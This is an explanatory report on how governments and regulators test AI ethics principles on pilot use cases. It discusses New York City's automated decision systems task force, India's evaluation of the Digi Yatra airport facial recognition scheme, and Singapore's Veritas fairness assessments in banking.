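# Choosing a pilot use case to test general AI principles

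## What does it mean to test AI principles on a use case?

AI principles are short, general requirements meant to apply to all or most AI systems, such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Governments, regulators, professional bodies and companies have published many lists of them. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had done so, and the lists are much alike. There are fewer records of what happens when someone applies a principle. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of how development teams can meet the European Union's AI Act, likewise reports many frameworks but little evidence of how they work once teams use them. Some organizations have therefore tested their principles on a first application.

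A benefits office might use software to calculate what each claimant should receive, and have to follow the principle "AI systems must be accountable". The principle alone does not tell staff what to do, so somebody has to turn it into checks that a project can pass or fail. For example, a named official signs every refusal, the claimant gets written reasons within ten days, and the office keeps a log that an appeal panel can read. Turning a principle into such checks is called operationalisation. The use case is one application in one setting, here benefit calculation in this office. The setting matters as much as the software. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a training scheme for engineers and ethics reviewers, gives the example of a surveillance camera, which calls for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school.

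A pilot is a first, limited trial, such as the office running its three checks for three months on new claims only. The pilot is a stress test if the organisers deliberately pick conditions under which a weak principle would visibly fail, such as claimants with irregular wages and a vendor who keeps the calculation secret. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with selected projects for a limited time to learn how its rules apply to them.

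Operationalisation can go wrong even when every check passes. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows from the social sciences the distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and the measurements that stand in for it. One of its examples, taken from Human Rights Watch, is Britain's Universal Credit, which measured monthly income over a rolling month that began when the person filed the claim. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system might then treat £2,000 as the monthly wage and deny the claimant money. Even if that decision left the claimant unable to pay the rent, it would pass the three accountability checks as long as an official had signed it, the letter gave the true reason (recorded earnings of £2,000), and the log was complete.

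### Four things a pilot may be testing

People who announce a pilot often leave open what is on trial. In the benefits office it could be any of these:

| On trial | What the pilot asks | Who has to act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The principles | Does "accountable" tell the office what to do, and is it the right thing to ask? | Whoever wrote the principles |
| The assessment method | Do two assessors with the same checklist reach the same verdict? | Whoever designed the checklist |
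| The AI system | Does the software get the payments right? | The developer or vendor |
| The organisation | Do officials read the file before they sign? | The office's managers |

British policy mostly uses "pilot" to mean a trial of a system. According to *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), the government's 2025 action plan tells public bodies to "Scan > Pilot > Scale", which means trying a prototype and rolling it out if it does well. The paper's 17 interviews, on AI in local government and in services for children with special educational needs, revealed many organisational failures. National guidance had told civil servants never to put sensitive information into public AI tools, but interviewees said that council staff were secretly pasting internal case notes into them, a problem that rewording the privacy principle would not fix.

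Prégent and Grinbaum's training sessions tested a method, and early sessions showed that participants could spot an ethical issue but still struggle to say which standard requirement it fell under. The cause could have been the exercise or overlap between the requirements. Most pilots leave similar doubt about the cause of a problem. If the benefits office sends out refusals without reasons, the principle may be vague, the checklist may have left reasons out, the software may be unable to produce them, or the staff may be too busy. Unless the organisers decide beforehand which of these they will hold fixed, they will probably blame whichever is easiest to change.

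Finding that a project complies with the principles is weak evidence about the principles themselves, because a compliance check takes them as given. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes audits inside companies, in which auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release, using those principles as a "North Star". This is a sensible way to audit a system, but it gives auditors no reason to ask whether the principles are good. Vague principles are also easier to satisfy than precise ones, so a project would be likely to pass even if the list were poor. If a project fails, the people who wrote the principles learn more only if somebody traces the failure back to the wording.

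### What a real test of principles can find

A principle may turn out to be too vague to apply, either because it rules nothing out or because two honest assessors read it in opposite ways. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the promise that AI will serve "the benefit of humanity", which nearly everyone can endorse because it commits them to almost nothing.

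Two principles may conflict. The log that lets an appeal panel hold the office to account also stores private facts about claimants, and Prégent and Grinbaum use audit logs as an example of gaining accountability but losing some privacy. In *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and Lu collected ten tensions and other interactions between principles from the literature. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), many developers do not know that these exist, so a team that fills in a form at its desk may well miss them.

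A harm may fall outside every principle on the list. Suppose people who cannot find their payslips give up on the office's new online form. They never apply, so the office never refuses them, and a duty to sign and explain refusals does not help them.

A duty may also be impossible to carry out. An official who must explain a refusal cannot do so if the vendor will not disclose how the calculation works. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed described councils as, to an extent, "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes.

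Any of these findings means the drafters need to revise the principles, by tightening a phrase, stating which principle gives way in a conflict, adding a missing principle or moving a duty to someone who can perform it. A pilot that could not have produced such a finding was not a test of the principles.

### Why principles need cases

Reviewers had noticed that AI principles were converging on the four classic principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). The similarity gave AI principles some credibility, which Mittelstadt thinks is premature. Doctors share the aim of patient health, and they have a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish them. AI developers have none of these to a comparable degree. They also work with words like "fairness" and "dignity", which people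 can sincerely endorse while disagreeing about what they require. That disagreement appears only when somebody puts the words into practice, and Mittelstadt writes that principles "remain vacuous until tested".

Mittelstadt's most useful point for anyone planning a pilot is that nobody can deduce a working requirement from a principle alone. Deriving one also takes facts about the technology and the setting, and a value judgement at each stage. If a benefits office interprets "accountability" as requiring a signature and a ten-day deadline, it has to defend those requirements separately, because wide agreement on the principle doesn't support them. Mittelstadt therefore asks for "bottom-up" case studies of AI systems in use, particularly inside companies that now keep outsiders away. By his own diagnosis, a pilot may supply some of the method that AI development lacks, but it doesn't change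 the field's aims, professional history or sanctions.

The main reply is that he judges principles by only one of their purposes. They give rule-writers a starting point, but they also shape what a profession takes seriously. Doctors once worked on the assumption that "doctor knows best", and naming respect for patient autonomy as a core principle helped to change that, even though the phrase is broad. So a principle may do some good even while it is vague. Mittelstadt, however, cites a meta-analysis of professional codes which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. And if a principle works by changing habits over years, a three-month pilot on one application will not detect its effect.

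Whittlestone and colleagues, writing a few months before Mittelstadt, put more weight on conflict. They define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals, whether apparent, contingent or fundamental, in which it seems necessary to give up one to get the other. A committee of the UK House of Lords had declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. That sounds right until one sets it beside a diagnostic algorithm that is more accurate than doctors and cannot explain itself, which patients might well want. The paper names four tensions as central:

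- better public services against privacy and autonomy
- more accurate prediction against fair and equal treatment
- personalisation against solidarity and citizenship
- the convenience of automation against self-actualisation and dignity

Some tensions between principles are strict trade-offs that require a political choice. Others come from the limits of current technology, and further research might resolve them. The paper recommends working through these tensions on a range of cases, so that neither the abstract list of principles nor the quirks of a single case determines the answer.

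Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, objects to the way people usually interpret such trade-offs. An extra demand on a model, such as equal error rates across groups or a form that officials can follow, requires more than a small loss of accuracy only if no model that meets it is nearly as accurate as the best one a developer could train. Many different models often perform about equally well, so nobody should assume in advance that no such model exists. Even if none does, a less accurate model need not lead to worse outcomes. Officials who understand a cruder calculation might catch its mistakes and so make fewer wrong payments.

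This narrows the case for tensions more than it refutes it. Whittlestone and colleagues already allow that some conflicts are only apparent, and Fazelpour grants that looking at the whole setting often reveals new trade-offs. But it does mean that a use case has to include the office where the model is used, because testers who examine the model alone can report a conflict that disappears in use or miss one that appears only in use.

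### New York City's task force

India tested its principles on one named application, facial recognition at airports. New York City had earlier done nearly the opposite, asking a panel for general recommendations and showing it very few systems. *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" that Richardson (2019) edited for critics of the process, traces how this happened. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or support policing. City officials objected that this would be hard to carry out and a security risk. After negotiations, the council dropped every disclosure requirement and passed a law that only created a task force. The task force was to recommend criteria and procedures on several questions: which systems to cover, how a person could get an explanation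 of a decision, how to detect disproportionate effects on protected groups, how to address the harm, what to publish, and whether archiving was feasible.

In April 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor had announced the panel, its chairs told a council hearing that it had not reviewed any New York systems. Richardson notes that members from outside government had asked repeatedly to do so. Her contributors wrote before they had the official report and did not review it. In that report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) stated that it had eventually agreed on a protocol for legal review and looked at four examples, from the city's transportation, police, education and fire departments. The report does not describe these systems, and none of its recommendations refers to them.

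The task force's recommendations were general. Members never agreed on what an automated decision system was, because the law's definition arguably included spreadsheets and internet searches. They acknowledged that consensus had sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Where the law called for a procedure to detect disproportionate impact, they advised the city to create a central structure to develop one, which left somebody else to work out the procedure. StateScoop, a news site, called the suggestions broad. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that there would be no quick answers on fairness and accountability. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, was the harshest critic. Its *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) dismissed the report as broad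 ideas that needed no task force.

New York's task force worked without cases and produced a vague report, but its members gave other reasons for the vagueness too. Twenty people had to agree, and some feared that detail would project more certainty than they had. They also chose not to single out any type of system, so that the advice would still apply to later technology. And because the city was so reluctant to disclose its systems, any method might have produced a thin report. Without another task force to compare it with, nobody can separate these causes.

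Two smaller episodes are better evidence for using cases. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force found that its community sessions went best when discussion began with a policy area that people felt close to. At a public forum in May 2019, two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex, testified about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance. The case involved a specific system and people who objected to it, but it fell outside the task force's remit because the law covered only city agencies. The task force listed private-sector systems, including those in housing, among the topics it had left unresolved.

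## Why did India test its principles on airport facial recognition, and what did it learn?

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wrote general principles for AI, then applied them to a named system and published the result, which New York's task force never managed to do. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) set out seven principles in February 2021: safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the "protection and reinforcement of positive human values". The last mainly concerns profiling people and using AI in ways that violate the fundamental rights in India's constitution. Six months later, in *Approach Document for India*, Satish and Syal (2021) explained how to put the principles into practice.

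NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), the third paper in the series, tested the principles on a first use case, facial recognition. Its case study was Digi Yatra, a scheme that identifies airline passengers by their faces. The draft went out for public comment in November 2022, and the final version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), appeared in April 2024. Vidhi, a think tank in New Delhi, had also worked on the draft.

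A Digi Yatra passenger registers in a phone app, which stores a travel credential on the phone. At the airport, cameras check the passenger's face at successive checkpoints, where officers and airline staff would otherwise check an identity card and a ticket. The scheme is voluntary, and officers of the Central Industrial Security Force, which guards the airports, still check the documents of anyone who has not signed up.

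### The stated reasons

According to both versions, the purpose was to find out how well NITI Aayog's approach worked and what difficulties it met. This tests the principles and the method for enforcing them, as well as whether one airport scheme complies.

Facial recognition was a reasonable choice. It speeds up routine checks but threatens privacy, equality, free speech and freedom of movement, so it should test several principles at once. NITI Aayog gave much weaker reasons for choosing Digi Yatra in particular. It called the project "an interesting use case" because of the risks of facial recognition in general, and added that a single project would allow a more focused examination.

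Digi Yatra's risks, however, differ from those of facial recognition in general. The same paper separates security uses, such as police searches and crowd monitoring, from non-security uses, such as unlocking a phone or contactless airport boarding. It reports that security uses increasingly stand out for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. NITI Aayog therefore chose facial recognition because it was dangerous, but tested its principles on one of the technology's milder uses.

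Other systems could have served as the test case. An annex lists 17 facial recognition systems that Indian public bodies had launched, tried or proposed, and labels seven of them as law enforcement. Police in Surat had been matching live camera feeds against a watchlist since 2015. Neither version's explanation of the choice compares Digi Yatra with any of these systems, or facial recognition with any other kind of AI.

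### How Digi Yatra reached NITI Aayog

The project's history suggests a more practical reason. The Ministry of Civil Aviation released a policy for Digi Yatra in 2018, and in 2019 a not-for-profit company, the Digi Yatra Foundation, took on the job of implementing it. In 2021 the foundation asked NITI Aayog to help find a start-up to develop the system.

NITI Aayog responded by setting up a committee of experts in face biometrics, machine learning, law, engineering and other fields. The committee had to define the risks, recommend ways of keeping to the principles, oversee the technical requirements and guide a proof of concept. On the committee's advice, NITI Aayog ran a competition for start-ups with the foundation, Amazon Web Services and the government's Atal Innovation Mission. The plan was to pilot the winning design at three airports.

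NITI Aayog was already helping to build an airport facial recognition system when it needed a first use case. This is the most likely reason for the choice, though it appears in neither version.

An advantage of this arrangement was that NITI Aayog, unlike New York's panel, could see the system's rules and influence its design before passengers used it. Some of the most useful work may have happened at that stage, when Digi Yatra's planners replaced their proposed central platform for managing passengers' identities with a design that keeps credentials on people's own phones. This change probably protects privacy more than most of the evaluation's recommendations would. It is unclear from the published history whether NITI Aayog's committee contributed to it.

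The disadvantage is that NITI Aayog had written the principles, advised on the project and helped to select its developer, so a bad result would have reflected on it in all three roles. The evaluation does include some unwelcome findings, and nothing shows that anyone suppressed others. Still, it treats NITI Aayog's own work as a safeguard. Under non-discrimination, it lists the start-up competition as an existing protection, because entrants had to run their algorithms on a public collection of 11,157 photographs of 1,000 people, many of them in disguise. Such a test can show whether software still recognises someone in a wig or sunglasses, but not whether it makes more mistakes with women than with men, a disparity that, according to the same paper, studies of facial recognition in India have found. The evaluation gives no error rates by group for Digi Yatra, which an outside evaluator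 would probably have asked for.

Responsibility for the findings also moved from NITI Aayog to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy between the two versions. The 2022 draft was NITI Aayog's own discussion paper, with Vidhi as "knowledge partner" and two NITI Aayog staff among the contributors. The 2024 paper is a Vidhi study funded by NITI Aayog. It opens with a disclaimer that NITI Aayog does not vouch for the data or the method and that responsibility for the findings "completely rests" with Vidhi. This may be a standard notice for research that NITI Aayog funds, but it is awkward for a test of principles, because the body that wrote the principles and would have to revise them has disclaimed responsibility for the results.

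### What the evaluation found

The core of both versions is a table that lists, for each principle, the protections already in Digi Yatra's policy and the additional ones it recommends. The summary below follows the 2024 version. Its "gap" column is partly inferred, because the original has no such column and often implies the problem only through the remedy.

| Principle | Existing safeguard | Gap | Main recommendation |
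|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Face readers must meet an international standard for face images | No named body publishes standards on errors, bias or explanations | Name an agency; build a set of labelled Indian face images; collect passenger feedback |
| Equality | Special handling for older and disabled passengers; manual checks if the technology fails | A "head of the family" might consent for other adults | Get explicit consent from each adult |
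| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | The start-up competition; a first check by an officer; the right to opt out | No standard for bias or for representative training data | Set such standards; keep manual checks for good; give notices in a local language as well as English |
| Privacy and security | Credentials stay on the phone; travel data goes after 24 hours; the right to opt out | The operator can change the deletion setting | Fix retention periods for each type of data; define any security exceptions |
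| Transparency | Audits by "independent teams" and government agencies | The policy does not make clear who the teams are | Specify the auditors and include some from outside government; state how likely errors are and what follows them |
| Accountability | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agents | No adequate route for complaints about Digi Yatra itself | Create a complaints procedure with an appeal; monitor the whole system |
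| Positive human values | (blank) | Security and government agencies can receive passenger data | Set rules for sharing that meet the Supreme Court's privacy test; let passengers withdraw consent and delete data |

The entry on family consent best shows the value of using a real case. Someone reading the word "equality" would be unlikely to think of a husband enrolling his wife's face in an airport database. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy objects that spouses and dependent parents can decide for themselves, and wants their explicit consent before the scheme creates a credential for them. This specific, checkable duty came from reading the operating rules of one project.

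The deletion rule shows how a project can satisfy a principle on paper. Digi Yatra's policy is to delete passengers' faces from the local airport's database 24 hours after departure, but its privacy guidelines allow the system to "change the data purge settings based on security requirements". Passengers have no way of knowing whether somebody has changed the setting. The evaluation recommends that an ethics committee identify the permitted exceptions, write them into the operating procedures and review them regularly. It also notes that the policy has no clear rule for deleting other passenger information, or copies of faces that other registries hold.

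The evaluators treated this as a gap in Digi Yatra's procedures, but it is also a gap in the privacy principle. The principle requires that only authorised persons have access to personal data, for "specified and necessary purposes" and with sufficient safeguards, but it does not specify who may authorise access or decide that a purpose is necessary. A security agency with an official order could keep a traveller's facial data for a year and argue that it complies. Neither version reported that the principle needed tightening.

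Data sharing raises the same problem in a more serious form. The privacy guidelines allow Digi Yatra to pass passenger data to any security agency, the central government or any other government agency, under whatever protocols apply at the time. According to the evaluation, this sharing must satisfy the *Puttaswamy* judgment of 2017, in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that judgment, a state measure that restricts privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Under a 2018 ruling, a proportionate measure must have a legitimate goal, be a suitable way of reaching it, have no equally effective but less restrictive alternative, and not affect the person disproportionately.

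This is a demanding test, and the evaluation does not apply it to Digi Yatra's sharing rule. For example, it does not discuss whether police could find a wanted traveller just as well by requesting one passenger's record from an airline. On sharing between agencies, it recommends only that the ethics committee draft rules.

Sharing data with security agencies falls under "positive human values", the only principle with empty cells in the table. The columns for relevant risks and for Digi Yatra's existing safeguards are blank in both the draft and the final version, so a printing error in one version can't be the cause. The paper gives no reason for the blanks. The evaluators may have found no safeguard, or they may have been unsure what the principle required. The phrase is the vaguest on the list, and blanks are what one would expect if nobody could turn it into a check.

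### Did the test change the principles?

India applied its seven principles to airport facial recognition but did not test the principles themselves. They appear in the 2024 table in the same words as in the 2022 draft. The table has columns for risks, safeguards and recommendations, but none for problems with the principle itself. The closing recommendations are addressed to lawmakers, developers, public bodies that buy facial recognition, and the people it affects. None of them asks NITI Aayog to reword, rank, add or drop a principle. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy tells public buyers to ensure their tenders comply with the 2021 papers, which takes for granted the principles that were supposed to be tested. India's 2025 national AI guidelines used a different set of principles, which came from finance.

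The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy may never have understood its job as a test of the principles. Its *Leveraging Responsible Tech* describes the work as a handbook that analyses the risks of Digi Yatra and suggests how to build the principles into it, which makes it a compliance review with advice.

The exercise turned general principles into practical requirements, some of them quite detailed. The transparency principle became a requirement that facial recognition software show which regions of a face contributed to a match, and by how much. Developers should set a confidence level below which the software gives no answer, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. They should report accuracy separately for different ages, genders and Indian face types. Public buyers should describe the problem they want to solve before asking for a particular technology, and should publish error rates.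 A team working on another facial recognition project could use all of this.

The final version also weakened some of the draft's recommendations and strengthened others. The draft said an agency "must" be named to publish standards on bias and errors, while the final version says one "may" be named. But the final version also extends most of the general recommendations to private companies, calls for clear rules on liability and mentions compensation for people who suffer financial loss.

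The largest cut was NITI Aayog's call for a data protection act that would bind state agencies, including the police, as well as private companies. The 2024 version replaces this passage with one line about the information technology ministry's ongoing work on a data protection framework. Parliament had already passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, which made part of the old text obsolete, although the table still refers to a "prospective" law. The draft's point about state agencies still applied, because the Act lets the central government exempt them on grounds such as the security of the state.

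### What an airport gate leaves untested

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, turns its distinctive features into numbers and compares those numbers with stored ones. One-to-one verification checks whether a traveller's live face matches the stored face of the person they claim to be. Phones also use this method. One-to-many search compares a face with every face in a collection, or gallery, to find out who the person is. Police use it to identify people seen on security cameras.

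The more photographs a face is compared with, the more false matches there will be. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. An airport gate that compares each passenger with a single photograph would let an impostor through about once in 100,000 attempts. A police search of a million photographs for someone who isn't among them would wrongly match ten innocent people on average. The police can reduce false matches by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

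Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy treats airport boarding as a use that is likely to be one-to-one. But the scheme also holds faces in a local airport database until after the flight, and a camera that searched that database to identify someone would be carrying out a fairly small one-to-many search. With 10,000 passengers (*N*) and the same invented error rate (*p*), the chance of at least one false match for someone not in the database is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 10 per cent. Whoever evaluates such a scheme therefore needs to know whether each gate checks a face against one record or searches the whole database.

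The bigger difference from police use is consent. The evaluation relies heavily on the right to opt out, or to have an officer check one's documents instead, and lists it as an existing safeguard under three of the seven principles (equality, inclusivity and privacy). If the software fails to recognise a passenger, they show an identity card and perhaps lose a few minutes. People in a police gallery have usually not agreed to be there and may not know they are, so they cannot opt out, and a false match can lead to an arrest.

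The same principles would therefore have been much harder to apply to Surat's live cameras. Equality would have meant deciding how many more false matches one group may suffer than another when the result is a police stop. A complaints procedure is little use to people who never learn that a camera flagged them, so accountability would have needed some other mechanism. Since the police could not have relied on consent, somebody would have had to work through the Supreme Court's proportionality test in full.

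The airport case is most misleading about transparency. Digi Yatra published its policy, and the evaluators praise this openness and want other facial recognition projects to copy it. But they allow "obvious exemptions", such as urgent surveillance to prevent a critical security threat. These cover many of the cases in which police would want to keep their methods secret. Because the evaluators weren't assessing a police system, they never had to say how broad the exemptions are, who grants them or when they end.

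NITI Aayog's choice was defensible. Policing is mainly a matter for India's states, and a police force might well have refused to open its systems to a think tank. A cooperative project with published rules was a sensible place to learn how to evaluate a system. Digi Yatra also raised a hard problem, since any government agency may be able to obtain the face data that passengers gave for boarding. The paper also warns that people who never enrolled can be harmed if their photographs end up in a gallery. But it raised these problems at the end of a review of an airport scheme and referred them to a committee. It still offered its general recommendations for all kinds of facial recognition.

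Digi Yatra may also be less likely to stay voluntary than the evaluation assumes. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy expects the scheme to cut costs by reducing the need for staff, but also wants airports to keep the manual route in the long run. If fewer officers check documents, people who decline facial recognition may wait longer. A long enough wait would make the scheme compulsory in practice. By the paper's account, Digi Yatra would then have to meet the *Puttaswamy* test, which it has so far avoided by being optional.

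### The World Economic Forum's two cases

The World Economic Forum, an international organisation that brings together companies and governments, had faced the same choice earlier and also began with travel. Its technology centre was NITI Aayog's partner on both 2021 papers. In 2020 the Forum published a framework for responsible facial recognition whose use case was "flow management", meaning moving people through places such as airports. Like NITI Aayog, it already had an interest in the field, because a consortium it had assembled launched a paperless travel pilot between Canada and the Netherlands in June 2019.

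The Forum then turned to police investigations, a harder case because suspects had not agreed to a face check as passengers had. It did not assume that the passenger rules would suit them, and in October 2021 it published a separate framework, written with Interpol, the Dutch police and others. Police forces tried it out, and the Forum issued a revised version in 2022.

The Indian researchers knew of the Forum's police framework, since both versions of their paper cite it in a passage explaining what an algorithm is. They could have taken the idea of a second case from it and used the airport evaluation as practice for a police one. Nobody tried the opposite order, so we can't tell whether starting with passengers improved the Forum's police framework. But the Forum's sequence does show that a body can start with an easy case and then take on a harder one.

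### Responses, and Digi Yatra since

In its response to the draft, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, faulted NITI Aayog for failing to address the threats from police use of facial recognition, according to MediaNama, a news site that covers Indian technology policy. The foundation also raised problems with Digi Yatra's policy and how it was working. It wrote its submission with Anupam Guha, a professor at IIT Bombay, according to Jain in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. The draft describes police systems and their dangers at some length, so the criticism is slightly too strong if it means that the draft ignored the police. But the foundation is right that NITI Aayog did not evaluate a police system.

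Other responses were friendlier. In *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University thanked NITI Aayog for seeking public comment on specific use cases (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022). The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, broadly supported the recommendations but wanted more safeguards and clarification (DSCI, 2025). The 2024 version still had Digi Yatra as its only case study.

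NITI Aayog's consultation had little chance of affecting the launch either. Comments closed on 30 November 2022, and the civil aviation minister launched Digi Yatra at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi the next day. In April 2024, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy noted that nobody had yet assessed in depth whether the scheme had improved service at those airports. The benefits described in the case study were therefore still forecasts.

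By late 2026 the government was extending Digi Yatra to international travel. Hindustan Times' *Government to test Digi Yatra at major airports for international departures* (2026) reported in September that the first stage would cover terminal entry and security. Passengers would scan the first page of their electronic passport and read its chip with a phone. The trials began in November at Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai, Kochi and Amritsar. Free Press Journal's *Digi Yatra Begins International Passenger Trials At 7 Indian Airports* (2026) reported that they were open to Indians with electronic passports on selected Air India and IndiGo flights. It also reported that these passengers still had to go through the usual immigration and document checks.

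The trials were due to finish at the end of December, and *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities* (Lalitha, 2026) reported that passenger feedback would inform a wider rollout in 2027. Both versions of the evaluation had recommended collecting this feedback, which should reveal slow gates and confusing screens. It is a poor way to find out whether a security agency has obtained a passenger's facial data or an operator has changed the deletion setting, because passengers would not know.

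## What first cases have other public bodies chosen?

NITI Aayog took its first case from a project it was already helping to build. Singapore's central bank picked two everyday banking functions, and the US standards institute invented harmless tasks. Australia's government asked agencies to bring their own AI projects, while the European Commission put out an open call and let respondents propose the use case. How these bodies chose affected what they could learn. Australian agencies, for example, put forward so few risky projects that the government gathered little evidence on how to oversee them.

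### Everyday banking in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018. There are 14 of them, according to *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters. A year later MAS announced Veritas, a project in which banks, insurers and technology firms would work out how to apply the principles. David Hardoon, MAS's special adviser on AI, told The Edge Singapore that the first step was to explore FEAT case by case, and mentioned lending to small businesses and setting insurance premiums as possibilities.

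In May 2020 MAS named the first two use cases: credit risk scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and customer marketing, which matches customers to products. MAS gave its reasons in a press release, reissued as The Asian Banker's *MAS announces fairness metrics to aid responsible AI adoption in financial services*. Credit scoring is critical to the industry, affects most customers and increasingly relies on AI, while marketing had "significant potential for AI adoption". These are better reasons than NITI Aayog gave for Digi Yatra, because they concern the chosen uses themselves. But MAS did not compare these uses with other candidates, such as fraud detection.

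MAS also narrowed the principles. Phase one dealt only with fairness, according to Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a presentation by an official in MAS's AI office. That left four of the 14 principles:

- AI-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify them.
- The firm can justify using personal attributes, such as nationality, as inputs.
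- The firm regularly reviews data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintended bias.
- The firm regularly reviews decisions to check that models behave as designed.

### Why lending suits fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Lending suits such metrics because each application is approved or rejected, a bank handles thousands of them, and borrowers later repay or default. In the invented example below, a bank's software assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups.

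| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 76% | 55% |
| Defaults among approved loans | 4 of 76 (5%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

An applicant who would repay has a 90 per cent chance of a loan in either group, so the bank is fair by the measure researchers call equality of opportunity. It is unfair when measured by equality of outcome, because it approves 76 per cent of group A and only 55 per cent of group B.

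The bank cannot fix the second without disrupting the first. To approve 76 people in group B, it would have to approve 21 more, but it has refused only five who would repay, so at least 16 of the 21 would default. If it cut group A to 55 approvals instead, it would have to refuse at least 17 more people who would repay.

Jain (2024), in *Fairness and discrimination in lending decisions*, imposed both kinds of equality on the data used to train a loan model. The model then accepted more applicants recorded as rejected by the lender. Jain says this may be fairer, but warns that it may not suit a lender worried about defaults.

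Even in lending, some of the figures in the table are hard to get, because a real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. For group B, it would see 55 loans and 10 defaults, and would have to estimate how many of the other 45 applicants would have repaid. The 90 per cent figures would therefore be partly guesswork, although the bank would know its approval rates.

### What the Veritas method asked of banks

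The Veritas teams knew that fairness had no single measure. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) describes the method they built. McCalman is at the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that worked on the marketing case with HSBC and an insurer's research lab. United Overseas Bank (UOB) and Element AI, an AI firm, worked on the credit scoring case.

The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor then judges how well it follows the fairness principles. The questions fall into five parts:

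1. Describe the system's objectives and context.
2. Examine the data and models for unintended bias.
3. Measure disadvantage.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes.
5. Examine how the firm monitors the system.

The method leaves the choice of fairness metric to the system's owners. They first identify whom the system could harm or benefit, then state what they think fairness requires and how they will measure it, and then give the assessor evidence that the system meets that standard. McCalman argues that different metrics express different ethical positions, so no method for a whole industry could prescribe one.

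The weakness is that a bank can choose a metric it already passes. The bank in the table could define fairness as equal treatment of people who would repay, report 90 per cent for both groups and satisfy the assessor. It would still refuse 45 of every 100 applicants in one group and 24 in the other. McCalman argues that outsiders can challenge the definition if the bank shares parts of its assessment with customers, regulators or the public. But the assessments were voluntary, and he could only hope that institutions would publish them.

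The pilot showed that the first fairness principle was too vague to settle a real decision, because "systematically disadvantaged" could refer to approval rates, error rates or something else. The consortium therefore required each bank to write down its interpretation, but did not change the principle's wording.

Marketing raised a different problem because an advertisement does no obvious harm by itself. HSBC's team reasoned that a marketing system is partly responsible for how a product affects people who would not have bought it without the marketing. They therefore used a simulated campaign for personal loans to check whether the marketing increased defaults compared with "walk-in" customers, both overall and in groups at particular risk.

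Jamieson and Lai (2021) report in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* that banks had historically approved fewer loans for foreign nationals. In the same HSBC simulation from phase one, hiding nationality from the software raised the rejection rate for foreign nationals, even though hiding it might seem the fairest choice. A bank that dropped nationality would therefore do worse on the first principle, although it would no longer have to justify using nationality under the second. HSBC's team concluded that using nationality was justified.

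Nobody outside the banks could see whether this held for real customers. The published case studies used synthetic or openly available data, because a full assessment would reveal a bank's objectives, performance and customer profiles. McCalman says that banks in the team also internally assessed similar systems of their own, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check those assessments. Jamieson and Lai concluded that it was still unclear how the principles would work beyond simulations.

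### From fairness to risk management

MAS announced the end of phase one in January 2021 and moved on to the other principles. Phase two ended in February 2022. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment* (2022) lists the consortium's teams and cases. The table combines both phases.

| Use case | Fairness | Ethics and accountability | Transparency |
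|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk scoring | Phase one | Not tested | Phase two |
| Customer marketing | Phase one | Phase two | Phase two |
| Insurance underwriting | Phase two | Not tested | Not tested |
| Insurance fraud detection | Not tested | Phase two | Not tested |

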